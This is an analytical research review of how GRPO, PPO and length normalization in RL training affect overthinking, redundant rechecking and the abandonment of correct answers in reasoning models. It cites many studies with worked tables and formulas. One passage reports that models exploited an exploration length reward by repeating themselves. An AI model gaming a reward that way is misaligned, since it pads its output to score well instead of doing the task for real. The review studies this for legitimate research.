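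## Does rewarding correct final answers reinforce needless rechecking?

An outcome reward alone gives a model no reason to recheck a correct answer. When the final answer is correct, GRPO gives a needless check as much credit as the reasoning that solved the problem, but it gives the same credit to a response that stops without the check. Rechecking should spread only if it leads to enough correct answers elsewhere in training, and then needless and even harmful checks can spread with it. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in one model but didn't show that shared credit was the cause.

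### Four attempts at the fence problem

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the fence problem, and two of them end in the right answer.

| What happens in the rollout | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 5 and stops | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| Reaches 5, rechecks, keeps 5 | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| Reaches 5, rechecks, changes it to 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Never reaches 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that all the tokens in a rollout share its advantage. The needless check therefore gets +1 in the rollout that ends correctly, while the sound reasoning gets −1 in the rollout that later abandons the correct answer.

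Training penalizes the good reasoning less than this suggests. The step from four gaps to five posts appears in three rollouts, with advantages of +1, +1 and −1, so the group's combined update makes that step more likely.

Lee and colleagues think that giving good reasoning negative credit can still lower accuracy. They blame it for a drop from 46.1% to 45.4% on AIME 2025, the benchmark where abandonment was most common, after they trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO. But a GRPO variant raised accuracy to 50.3% even though it also gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so shared credit can't fully explain the drop. The 0.7-point drop may also be chance, since the benchmark has only 30 problems.

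### Stopping gets credit too

Just after writing 5, the model can stop or recheck. In the table, one rollout stops there and gets +1, while two recheck, one getting +1 and the other −1. On balance, training on this group reinforces stopping.

The policy gradient theorem, from which Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO, gives the average effect. If the model rechecks with probability w, the push towards rechecking is

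push = w(1 − w) × [P(correct | recheck) − P(correct | stop)]

(This is the push on the log-odds of rechecking, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation and limits the size of each update.)

When the model already has the right answer, stopping always succeeds, while rechecking succeeds with probability 1 − f, where f is the overturn rate. The push toward rechecking is therefore −w(1 − w)f. When the answer is wrong, stopping always fails and rechecking succeeds with probability g, the repair rate, so the push is +w(1 − w)g.

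If rechecks never overturn a right answer, f is zero, and the reward neither encourages nor discourages the extra tokens. If they sometimes do, the reward discourages rechecking.

These are averages, and single updates can differ from them. An update makes rechecking more likely if both successful rollouts in a group happen to recheck, and less likely if neither does. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the credit that reaches low-influence tokens as mostly high-variance noise. Noise could make rechecking more or less common in one training run, but it wouldn't explain a consistent increase across many runs.

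Redundant checks do lower the reward when they use up the token limit. Lee and colleagues show two traces in which a model states the right answer to an AIME problem, keeps verifying it, and runs out of tokens before giving a final answer. An outcome reward would score both as failures.

### How harmful rechecks can spread

A model can't be sure whether its answer is right. Suppose it can't tell at all, so it rechecks right and wrong answers equally often. If a share p of its first answers is right, the average push becomes

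push = w(1 − w) × [(1 − p)g − pf]

This is positive exactly when rechecking raises accuracy, which is the break-even condition again.

In the earlier example with p = 50%, g = 20% and f = 2%, 1,000 rechecks produced a net gain of 90 correct answers. Training on these results would reinforce rechecking in general, even though 10 of the rechecks overturned a right answer and 490 needlessly confirmed one. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce harmful rechecking, but only if rechecking succeeds often enough on other answers and the model can't tell which answers need it. A model that recognised its own correct answers could learn to recheck only the wrong ones.

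Reasoning models seem to repair enough mistakes for this to matter. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, among traces with at least one detected fault, the success rate was 39 percentage points higher when the model corrected itself, although this is a correlation.

Training can also reduce the harm that rechecks do, as the formula predicts. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model that draws an image and then revises it. Over 1,000 training updates, the share of initially correct images that the model's revisions damaged fell from 20% to 10%, while successful repairs rose from 11% to 38% of edits. *ThinkTwice* (2026) reports that, during training, a language model's second attempts shifted from correcting solutions to preserving them, partly because fewer first solutions were wrong.

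However, the better a model gets at repairing wrong answers, the less it gains from improving its first answers. Raising p by one point raises final accuracy by only 1 − f − g points, or 0.78 with the rates above, mainly because rechecking would have repaired some of those answers anyway. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) makes this argument and finds that, in models that answer questions about videos, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward made reflection more useful but did not improve first answers. In mathematics, though, Kang and colleagues found that most of the improvement was in the first answer, so this effect doesn't always dominate.

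### Checking words during training

Wei and colleagues looked directly for growth in overthinking during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no earlier fine-tuning, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. They went through each rollout's reasoning sentence by sentence to find the first point where a program could extract a correct answer, then counted words related to checking before and after it.

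Wei and colleagues found that during training, the model made more checks both before and after it first reached the correct answer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose. The earlier checks may help the model find the answer. The later ones come when it already has the correct answer, so their increase suggests more redundant rechecking. Wei and colleagues didn't count how often these later checks overturned the answer, so the increase isn't evidence that the model abandoned correct answers more often.

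They also compared successful and failed rollouts for the same problem. Because a failed rollout may never contain the right answer, they counted how often each rollout repeated its own final answer. Successful rollouts did so more often. They call the difference early in training slight, but suggest that it starts a feedback loop in which GRPO rewards the successful rollouts and so makes the extra checking in them more common in later rollouts.

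Their example is a problem about how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. Early in training, the model correctly finds 3 hours and 24 minutes but gives 344 as its final answer. Later it converts the time correctly and answers 204. Later still, it answers 204, writes "Wait, let's ensure all steps are accurate", repeats the calculation and answers 204 again. This last check is redundant, but it includes the conversion to minutes, so it would probably have caught the early mistake.

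To explain the increase, Wei and colleagues split the training update at the first correct answer:

update ≈ average over rollouts of (A ÷ Z) × (S_before + S_after)

A is the rollout's advantage and Z is the number of sentences in its reasoning. S_before is the sum of the changes to the model's parameters that would make each sentence more likely, taken over the sentences up to and including the one where the correct answer appears. S_after is the same sum over the sentences that follow. The same advantage multiplies both sums, so GRPO can't reward the solution without also rewarding whatever comes after it.

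The formula is an approximation. It treats sentences as single units, although GRPO works on tokens, and it describes only a small step away from the current model. It also leaves out the final write-up that follows the reasoning and GRPO's limit on the size of updates. Wei and colleagues add that training reinforces later sentences on average only if continuing past the answer goes together with a positive advantage, so the formula doesn't mean that training reinforces every later sentence.

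This condition is easy to meet because only rollouts that reach a right answer have sentences in S_after, and usually most of those rollouts finish correctly. But the formula has no separate term for the decision to stop, which gets the same positive credit in successful rollouts that end as soon as they reach the answer. The formula shows how needless checks receive credit, but not why they should become more common than stopping.

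### Does success cause the checking, or checking the success?

The comparison of repeated answers is biased towards finding more repeats in successful rollouts, because it counts only repeats of the final answer. If the correct answer is 5, a rollout that states 5 three times and then finishes with 4 scores zero, even though it repeated the correct answer twice. Rollouts that keep changing their answer will tend to score low and also tend to fail. The measure therefore partly reflects a rollout's consistency, which alone could explain a slight difference between successful and failed rollouts.

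Even a real difference wouldn't mean that checking causes success. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tested this with models that operate a computer through typed commands. Giving the models extra credit for verification changed how much they verified but didn't improve their performance. The paper concludes that verification accompanies success without directly causing it. Checking a command's effects is different from rechecking a sum, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

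A behaviour can spread without causing success, though. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = covariance of (new probability ÷ old probability, trait)

In a simulation, a simple model was trained to choose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. Some responses had a trait that the reward ignored, and the trait became more common when it was correlated with the quality being rewarded. Needless rechecking could be such a trait. If training raises the probability of responses with many needless checks more than that of other responses, the average number of checks rises.

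In that simulation, each response was tied to its trait. A reasoning model can choose whether to recheck after it has written its answer, so training can make a right answer more likely without making the model more likely to recheck it. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of rollouts and needlessly rechecks half of those. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and it still rechecks half of its right answers, the share of rollouts with a needless check doubles from 20% to 40%.

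This can't fully explain Wei and colleagues' word counts, because they counted checking words only in rollouts that had reached a right answer, so something else must have increased those words. Rechecking may have helped on other answers, as in the example with 1,000 rechecks. A single run can't separate this from other possible causes, such as the way GRPO averages over responses of different lengths. The team's remedy doesn't identify the cause either. Training on copies of rollouts that stop soon after the answer shortens traces, but it both adds a preference for stopping and changes how credit is shared.

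The choice of model also matters. General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, which was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the only one of Kou and colleagues' 18 zero-RL models in which "wait" went from nearly absent to common. Other base models may not develop the habit as readily.

### Longer responses are not always worse ones

In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what GRPO adds to a response. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct with an outcome reward and had another language model label each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The average response grew from 5,727 tokens to 6,936, while the share of useful steps rose from 54.8% to 56.8%. If all steps were equally long, about 800 of the 1,200 extra tokens were useful and 400 weren't. Training on a different set of problems lengthened responses more, with a similar split. GRPO did add low-value material, but most of the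 added text seems to have been useful, and average accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points.

GRPO doesn't always lengthen responses. Wei and colleagues also applied it to three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, and the average number of reasoning tokens fell by 4%, 2% and 9%. Training cut off responses at 28,000 tokens, which may have penalised the longest ones. In some of Kou and colleagues' runs, GRPO eliminated the word "wait" completely. If shared credit were enough to make rechecking grow, rechecking should have grown in these runs too.

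A more direct test would give each part of a response its own credit. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, did this for small models solving mathematics problems:

1. They cut each response at five points.
2. They sampled up to four continuations from each cut and recorded how many ended correctly.
3. They credited each segment with the change in that success rate.

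With perfect estimates, this method would give a redundant check no extra credit and would penalize a step that overturned a right answer. After the same number of updates, it scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and with equal token budgets the method scored 14.3 points lower.

The small lead at equal updates suggests that averaging over many rollouts corrects much of the misplaced credit. However, Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, not overthinking, and the responses in their experiment were at most 380 tokens long, which leaves little room for rechecking. Shared credit could do more damage in traces of 10,000 tokens.

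### Confirming an answer and changing it

Other studies seem to contradict the finding that successful rollouts recheck more. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that across ten reasoning models, more review of earlier steps was associated with lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that explicit changes of approach, such as "let me try another way", were over four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones.

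The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues compared rollouts for the same problem, whereas Lee and colleagues pooled traces from all 30 problems of AIME 2024 and compared right and wrong ones of similar length. In the shortest fifth of traces, wrong ones recalculated the same numbers about three times as often as right ones (14.6 times per 100 words, against 4.9). Harder problems probably require more calculation and produce more errors, so difficulty could explain some of that gap. Hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" were about equally frequent in right and wrong traces.

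The studies also counted different behaviours. Repeating a final answer confirms it, whereas announcing a new approach usually means the model has rejected something. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* suggests that the rejected attempts cause much of the harm. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length or the amount of review, and cutting those lines out of a trace significantly improved accuracy. The improvement is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the trace and observed the effect.

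After writing "wait", a model may either confirm its answer or change it, so training that makes "wait" more likely because of successful repairs can also produce more needless checks. When the original answer is correct, a check that confirms it leads to a reward of 1, and one that overturns it leads to 0. An outcome reward can therefore make a model recheck more often while making each recheck less likely to overturn a correct answer.

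## Do reinforcement learning algorithms favour longer answers?

Some reinforcement learning algorithms favour longer answers, mainly when the answer is wrong. The original version of GRPO penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. Common implementations of PPO can have a similar effect. A few teams have also rewarded length on purpose. These incentives may explain part of the growth in response length during training, but the studies of them measure length and accuracy, not how often models abandon correct answers.

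### Dividing by length

The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over the group, so it divides each rollout's advantage by its length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0001 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this favours longer responses among wrong answers and shorter ones among right answers.

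Suppose a model answers the same problem four times, reaching its answer after 1,000 tokens each time. In two of the rollouts, it then uses another 1,000 tokens to recheck the answer, without changing it.

| Rollout | Length | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stops | 1,000 | +1 | +0.0010 |
| Right, rechecks | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, stops | 1,000 | −1 | −0.0010 |
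| Wrong, rechecks | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Stopping gets more credit than rechecking after a right answer, but a larger penalty after a wrong one. If the model can't tell whether it is right, it makes the same choice in both cases, and the credit and penalty cancel (+0.0010 and −0.0010 for stopping, +0.0005 and −0.0005 for rechecking). The division can therefore lengthen wrong answers only if the model behaves differently when it is wrong, for instance because it is less certain.

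Continuing to reason only after a wrong answer would be a good habit, except when the model mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. Dividing by the trace's length also weakens the penalty for abandoning a correct answer in a long trace. If a model overturns a correct answer at the end of a 10,000-token trace, the tokens that overturn it get a tenth of the penalty they would get in a 1,000-token trace.

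Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, also consider the bias minor in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They found a much larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that divides by length in the same way, but this effect made responses shorter. GSPO's limit on the size of updates discards more tokens from wrong answers than from right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates. When they trained the same image-reading model with each algorithm under otherwise identical settings, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow under GSPO too.

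### What Dr. GRPO changed

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides the loss by a constant instead of the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions. Responses became longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong responses substantially shorter and kept accuracy about the same. (The team plots these results without giving figures.)

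Wrong responses were shorter with Dr. GRPO, and the team concludes from this that it reduces overthinking. But many of those responses may never have contained the right answer, so their shorter length doesn't support that conclusion. The experiment also changed two parts of the formula at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Their measurements of DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggest that dividing by length is not the main reason for its long responses. Wrong responses averaged 1,039 characters in the base model and 8,206 in R1-Zero, but right responses also grew about eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965. Dividing by length favours shorter right answers, so something else must have lengthened them. Part of the increase may come from harder problems that only R1-Zero could solve.

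Other measurements support a bias towards longer wrong answers, though its size varies. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on right and wrong responses together produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems from 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports a larger gap in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers became much longer than right ones under the original averaging. Responses to the same problem varied far more in length in this model than in a distilled reasoning model. Dividing by length has more effect when lengths vary more, so the bias may be strongest in zero-RL, which starts from a base model.

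### What recipes use in 2026

Many open recipes have stopped dividing each response's loss by its length. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that verl, an open-source training framework, now averages the loss over all the tokens in a group by default. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses the same rule. Every token in a group then has equal weight, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a lighter penalty per token.

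Averaging over all tokens has a different bias, because it gives longer answers more weight. If there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the wrong ones average 10,000 tokens and the right ones 1,000, the wrong answers have ten times as much combined weight in the update. Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on four pairings of model and training set. Averaging over all tokens gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four, but lower final accuracy in three. They propose averaging right and wrong answers separately.

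According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces the biases but makes updates noisier. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), still recommends it to teams whose models' responses are getting longer without becoming more accurate. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a new model was trained with the original averaging, although that method is still in use. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish which method they use.

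Changing the average doesn't stop responses from growing. Nohara and colleagues based their training on DAPO's recipe, and responses still became longer throughout a stable preliminary run.

### PPO and negative rewards

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for PPO. PPO's second network estimates, after each token, what reward the response will eventually get. The change in this estimate from one token to the next is written δ. A token's advantage combines the changes that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

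advantage of token t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.95 is a common choice. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The only reward comes at the end of the response, and it isn't zero.
- The loss is an average over the response's T tokens.
- Before the last token, the estimate never changes by more than a small amount ε at a time.
- The final surprise, R, which is the reward minus the last estimate, has the same sign as the reward.

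The derivation adds up the advantages of all the tokens. R counts once in the last token's advantage, λ times in the one before, λ² times in the one before that, and so on. In a long response these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20 when λ is 0.95. Dividing by T gives:

average loss ≈ −R ÷ [T(1 − λ)], with an error of up to about ε ÷ (1 − λ)

If R is −1 and λ is 0.95, the main term is 0.02 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.002 for one of 10,000. Training minimises the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative. When the reward is positive, the sign flips and shorter responses have the lower loss. If λ is 1, R is added T times, which cancels the division by T and removes the effect of length from the main term, but errors in the estimates then build up as the response grows.

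The effect depends on dividing by the response length, T. Without that step, the main term would be −R/(1 − λ) at any length. Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The two teams' explanations are therefore closer than they seem. Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu's team ignores that the sum over tokens also grows with length. This objection holds for the loss for a whole response, but each token's share still shrinks as the response gets longer.

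The proof also gives little assurance about long traces, because the main term shrinks with length but the error bound doesn't. For a 10,000-token response with R = −1, the main term is larger than the error bound only if the estimate never changes by more than 0.0001 per token.

A more direct reason to expect longer responses is that training penalises the token that ends a wrong response, which makes the model less likely to stop there. With λ at 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of R, so the penalty for a wrong answer falls almost entirely on the closing tokens. If the model abandoned a correct answer thousands of tokens earlier, PPO penalises that step only if the second network lowered its estimate of the chance of success at that point.

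To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they trained with GRPO on four unsolved problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Because identical rewards produce no advantage under GRPO, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model remained.

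### Shortening traces with eight problems

If failure lengthens responses and success shortens them, a model could learn to give shorter responses by training on problems it sometimes solves. Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose a second phase of reinforcement learning on such problems. They applied PPO to two distilled models using only eight problems from the MATH training set. The reward was +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer.

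| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
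| 7B, AMC 2023 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

(AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions.)

Responses became 54% shorter on average for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger. Accuracy fell on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models, although the team says it held steady or improved. The overall averages rose only because of MMLU-STEM, where some of the gain may come from learning to put answers in a box. The team also chose which model versions to report by looking for short responses with reasonable accuracy.

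On MATH-500, the smaller model lost the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 500. Shorter traces may have prevented some abandonment, but if so, the model lost even more correct answers in other ways. However, when the smaller model always chose its most probable next token, the second phase raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 70% to 81%.

### Rewarding length on purpose

Early in 2025, some researchers treated longer responses as a route to better reasoning. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, added what they call an exploration reward to PPO. In its simplest form, the total reward was:

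reward = 0.8 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.2 × C ÷ length

C is a positive constant. The second term is a penalty that shrinks as the response grows, whether or not the answer is right. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 halves it, while adding 1,000 tokens to a 10,000-token response reduces it by only about a tenth. GRPO's division by length creates a similar incentive to lengthen responses, but only for wrong answers, which it weights by −1/length.

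Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses didn't get longer with an outcome reward alone. They did get longer with the exploration reward, and the model began to backtrack and verify its work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses got longer with an outcome reward alone in mathematics but not in programming.

One of the team's examples shows redundant rechecking. The task was to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The Llama model trained with the exploration reward reached the correct answer, 1/2, at step 7, then continued to step 23, trying other approaches that led to the same answer. The model trained without that reward stopped after six steps with a wrong answer, 2/9. The first model's extra steps were useless, but the example doesn't show that they did harm.

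Ye and colleagues found that models often exploited the length reward by repeating themselves, so they also had GPT-4o score the effort and creativity of each response. With exploration rewards, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, or three more problems out of 30. They didn't report a score for training with the outcome reward alone, so the gain may not come from the exploration rewards.

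In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained without correct answers, instead rewarding a valid answer format and a moderate length, with the highest reward at half the maximum length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 53.0% after training on correct answers. Its responses first became shorter, then grew by 14%, and words the team classed as reflective became more common, especially on hard problems. These included "wait" and "recheck" but also "since", "but" and "step", so the increase doesn't measure rechecking.

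The team also describes "over-reflection", in which a model keeps switching approaches on a complex problem and often fails. This resembles abandonment, but they don't report how often it happened or whether the model had already found the right answer. When they tried a reward that rose steadily with length, 52.9% of responses hit the length limit by step 54.

### Longer traces and scattered answers

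Longer responses do not necessarily contain more rechecking. Liu and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero's training code among the implementations that divide by length. Yet Kou and colleagues found that its 32-billion-parameter model almost never wrote "wait", though it may have checked its work in other words. In *SCOPE-RL*, most of the text that GRPO added appeared to be useful.

The closest evidence on abandonment comes from Nohara and colleagues, who trained three small models to produce responses of different average lengths, mostly by varying a length penalty. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and they averaged more than 12,000.

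They then sampled many responses to each problem and looked at the most common answer. As responses grew longer, this answer was correct on more problems, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. But a growing share of individual responses ended with some other answer. Truncated responses don't seem to explain the fall in accuracy, since accuracy still fell in one of the models when the team doubled the length limit to 64,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, however, two of the models kept improving as their responses grew.

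Models could produce this scatter by reaching the common answer and then abandoning it, or by making an early mistake and never reaching it. Nohara and colleagues compared only final answers, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. They also varied length mainly through penalties, so their results don't show what dividing by length does. A direct test would train the same model with and without the division, then count how often each version abandons a correct answer.

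## Does training on hard problems cause harm on easy ones?

Training on hard problems can lengthen a model's responses to easy ones, and in some experiments it also lowered accuracy on easy problems. None of those experiments shows that extra rechecking caused the drop, or that models abandoned more correct answers.

The hypothesis is that training on hard problems, where first answers are often wrong, rewards rechecking, and that the model then also rechecks easy problems, where first answers are usually right and rechecking lowers accuracy. With the repair rate of 20% and overturn rate of 2% used earlier, rechecking every answer raises accuracy by 13.4 points on hard problems if the model gets 30% of them right at first, but lowers it by 1.6 points on easy problems if the model gets 98% of them right at first.

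This calculation assumes that the model rechecks every answer and that the overturn rate is the same on hard and easy problems. The rate may well be lower on easy problems, but it would have to fall below about 0.4% for rechecking to stop doing net harm on them.

### Why developers remove easy problems

Developers often filter out easy problems because a GRPO group whose answers are all correct uses computing power but produces no update. *DLER* (2025) describes discarding groups whose rewards are all the same and sampling new problems until the batch is full. *SRPO* (2025) leaves out problems that the model solved in every rollout during a pass through the data, but keeps those it never solved. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a larger pool down to nearly one million of the most difficult, high-quality tasks.

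Some developers keep a few solved problems in training for other reasons. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing them all made training unstable, so the team drew from a pool of solved problems 10% of the time.

Discarding an all-correct group loses no training signal, but removing the problem can, because a later group might have contained a failure. Suppose a model abandons the correct answer in 2% of its rollouts on a problem that it otherwise always solves. About 72% of groups of 16 will be all correct, so a developer who removes the problem after one such group will probably do so before training has penalised a single reversal. Smaller samples miss such failures even more often. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) estimates difficulty from five rollouts and keeps problems within a chosen range, and the model in this example would solve all five 90% of the time.

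### What one failure in sixteen teaches

Suppose the problem stays in the training set and all 16 rollouts in a group reach the right answer by the same reasoning, but one then changes its answer. The advantages are the same as in the earlier 16-rollout example.

| After reaching the right answer | Rollouts | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 5 | +0.26 | +1.29 |
| Rechecks and keeps it | 10 | +0.26 | +2.58 |
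| Rechecks and changes it | 1 | −3.87 | −3.87 |

The totals add up to zero, so the reasoning that all 16 rollouts share gets no net reward or penalty. The reversal gets a strong penalty, and rechecking in general gets a weaker one (2.58 − 3.87 = −1.29), even though ten of the eleven rechecks did no harm.

In an evenly split group, a wrong rollout would get only −1. Much of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the penalties would be −0.94 and −0.5.

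Training on easy problems that a model occasionally gets wrong could therefore help discourage it from abandoning correct answers. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, and testing it would require counting reversals after training with and without such problems.

### Does the habit spread to easy problems?

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a model already solved in every rollout when reinforcement learning began. GRPO initially gives no update on these problems, but the model's responses to them still grew longer, in both the training and test sets. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common in responses to both easy and hard test problems, especially the hard ones.

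Wu and colleagues call this "cross-difficulty policy interference", meaning that learning on hard problems makes such words more likely on all problems. However, they infer the role of hard problems from these trends and didn't test it by varying the difficulty of the training set. Fine-tuning the same base model also lengthened its responses to solved problems, so reinforcement learning on hard problems isn't the only possible cause. Their word list includes "then", "some" and "all", so it is a rough measure of rechecking.

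Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, explain how behaviour can change on a problem that gives no update of its own. The same parameters produce every response, so an update from hard problems also shifts the probabilities on easy ones:

change in log p(token | easy problem) ≈ η × ρ × [∇ log p(token | easy problem) · g]

Here η is the learning rate, ρ is the share of hard problems in training, and g is the average update they produce. ∇ log p is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the token's probability. If g points partly in that direction, the token becomes more likely. Under this formula, "wait" could become more or less common on easy problems, so the effect has to be measured.

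Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two separate runs, both with a 4,096-token limit. One run used a full set of mathematics problems, and the other used only those that the base model had solved in at most four of eight attempts. To measure side effects, they kept several sets of easy problems fixed and compared the length of the model's later responses with the shortest average length at which it had still met their accuracy requirement.

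After 400 steps, responses to easy problems were 40–45% above that reference length with the full set and 50–58% above it with hard problems only. Overall accuracy rose by 11.8 points in both runs. This is the best evidence that harder training problems lengthen responses to easy ones, since the runs shared a base model and a token limit. But the effect is modest, as responses were only 7–9% longer after hard-only training than after training on the full set. Most of the growth occurred in both runs. Hard problems may have caused some of that shared growth, since the full set also contained them, but measuring how much would require a run on easy problems alone.

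The team also examined 5,824 responses to 26 easy problems and found that reflection words and repeated phrases became much more common during training. These responses came from the run on the full set, so they don't show how training only on hard problems affects rechecking.

Other evidence that habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones is weaker. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that SRPO's method of removing solved problems sharply lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses late in training. But it measured length on the training batches, which by then contained harder problems. Most models recheck more on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show where the habit came from.

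### Does longer reasoning cost accuracy on easy problems?

In Wan and colleagues' run on the full set, accuracy on the easy problems stayed largely stable while responses grew longer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also found little connection between length and accuracy on easy questions. It compared longer and shorter responses to the same question from three Qwen3 models, and counted a question as easy if the model solved it more than 75% of the time. On questions of medium difficulty, accuracy peaked near the usual length.

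These results are evidence against a large loss, but they can't rule out a small one. In the example above, rechecking every easy answer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which would be hard to see in a plot of accuracy over 26 problems.

*ReasonOps* (2026), by contrast, suggests that reflection may do harm on easy problems. It sorted the steps in reasoning traces into "committal" ones, such as drawing an inference, and "reflective" ones, such as proposing a hypothesis or qualifying a claim. On easy problems, committal steps outnumbered reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces but by only 7.5 in incorrect ones. On hard problems, this gap did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect traces. However, incorrect traces on easy problems may contain more reflection because the model had already made a mistake.

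### Adding easier problems back

If filtering out easy problems makes models verbose, putting some back should make them more concise. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shorter but not Worse* with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, already a reasoning model. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem, removed only the problems the model solved every time, and gave extra weight to moderately easy ones.

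Training had two stages, both using GRPO with an outcome reward and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The first ran for 1,050 steps on this mix. The second ran for 255 steps on about 14,500 other problems, ordered from moderately solvable to harder. The table shows results with a limit of about 42,000 tokens during testing. (GSM-Plus contains altered versions of grade-school word problems.)

| Benchmark and measure | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
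|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025, tokens | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| MATH-500, tokens | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus, accuracy | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
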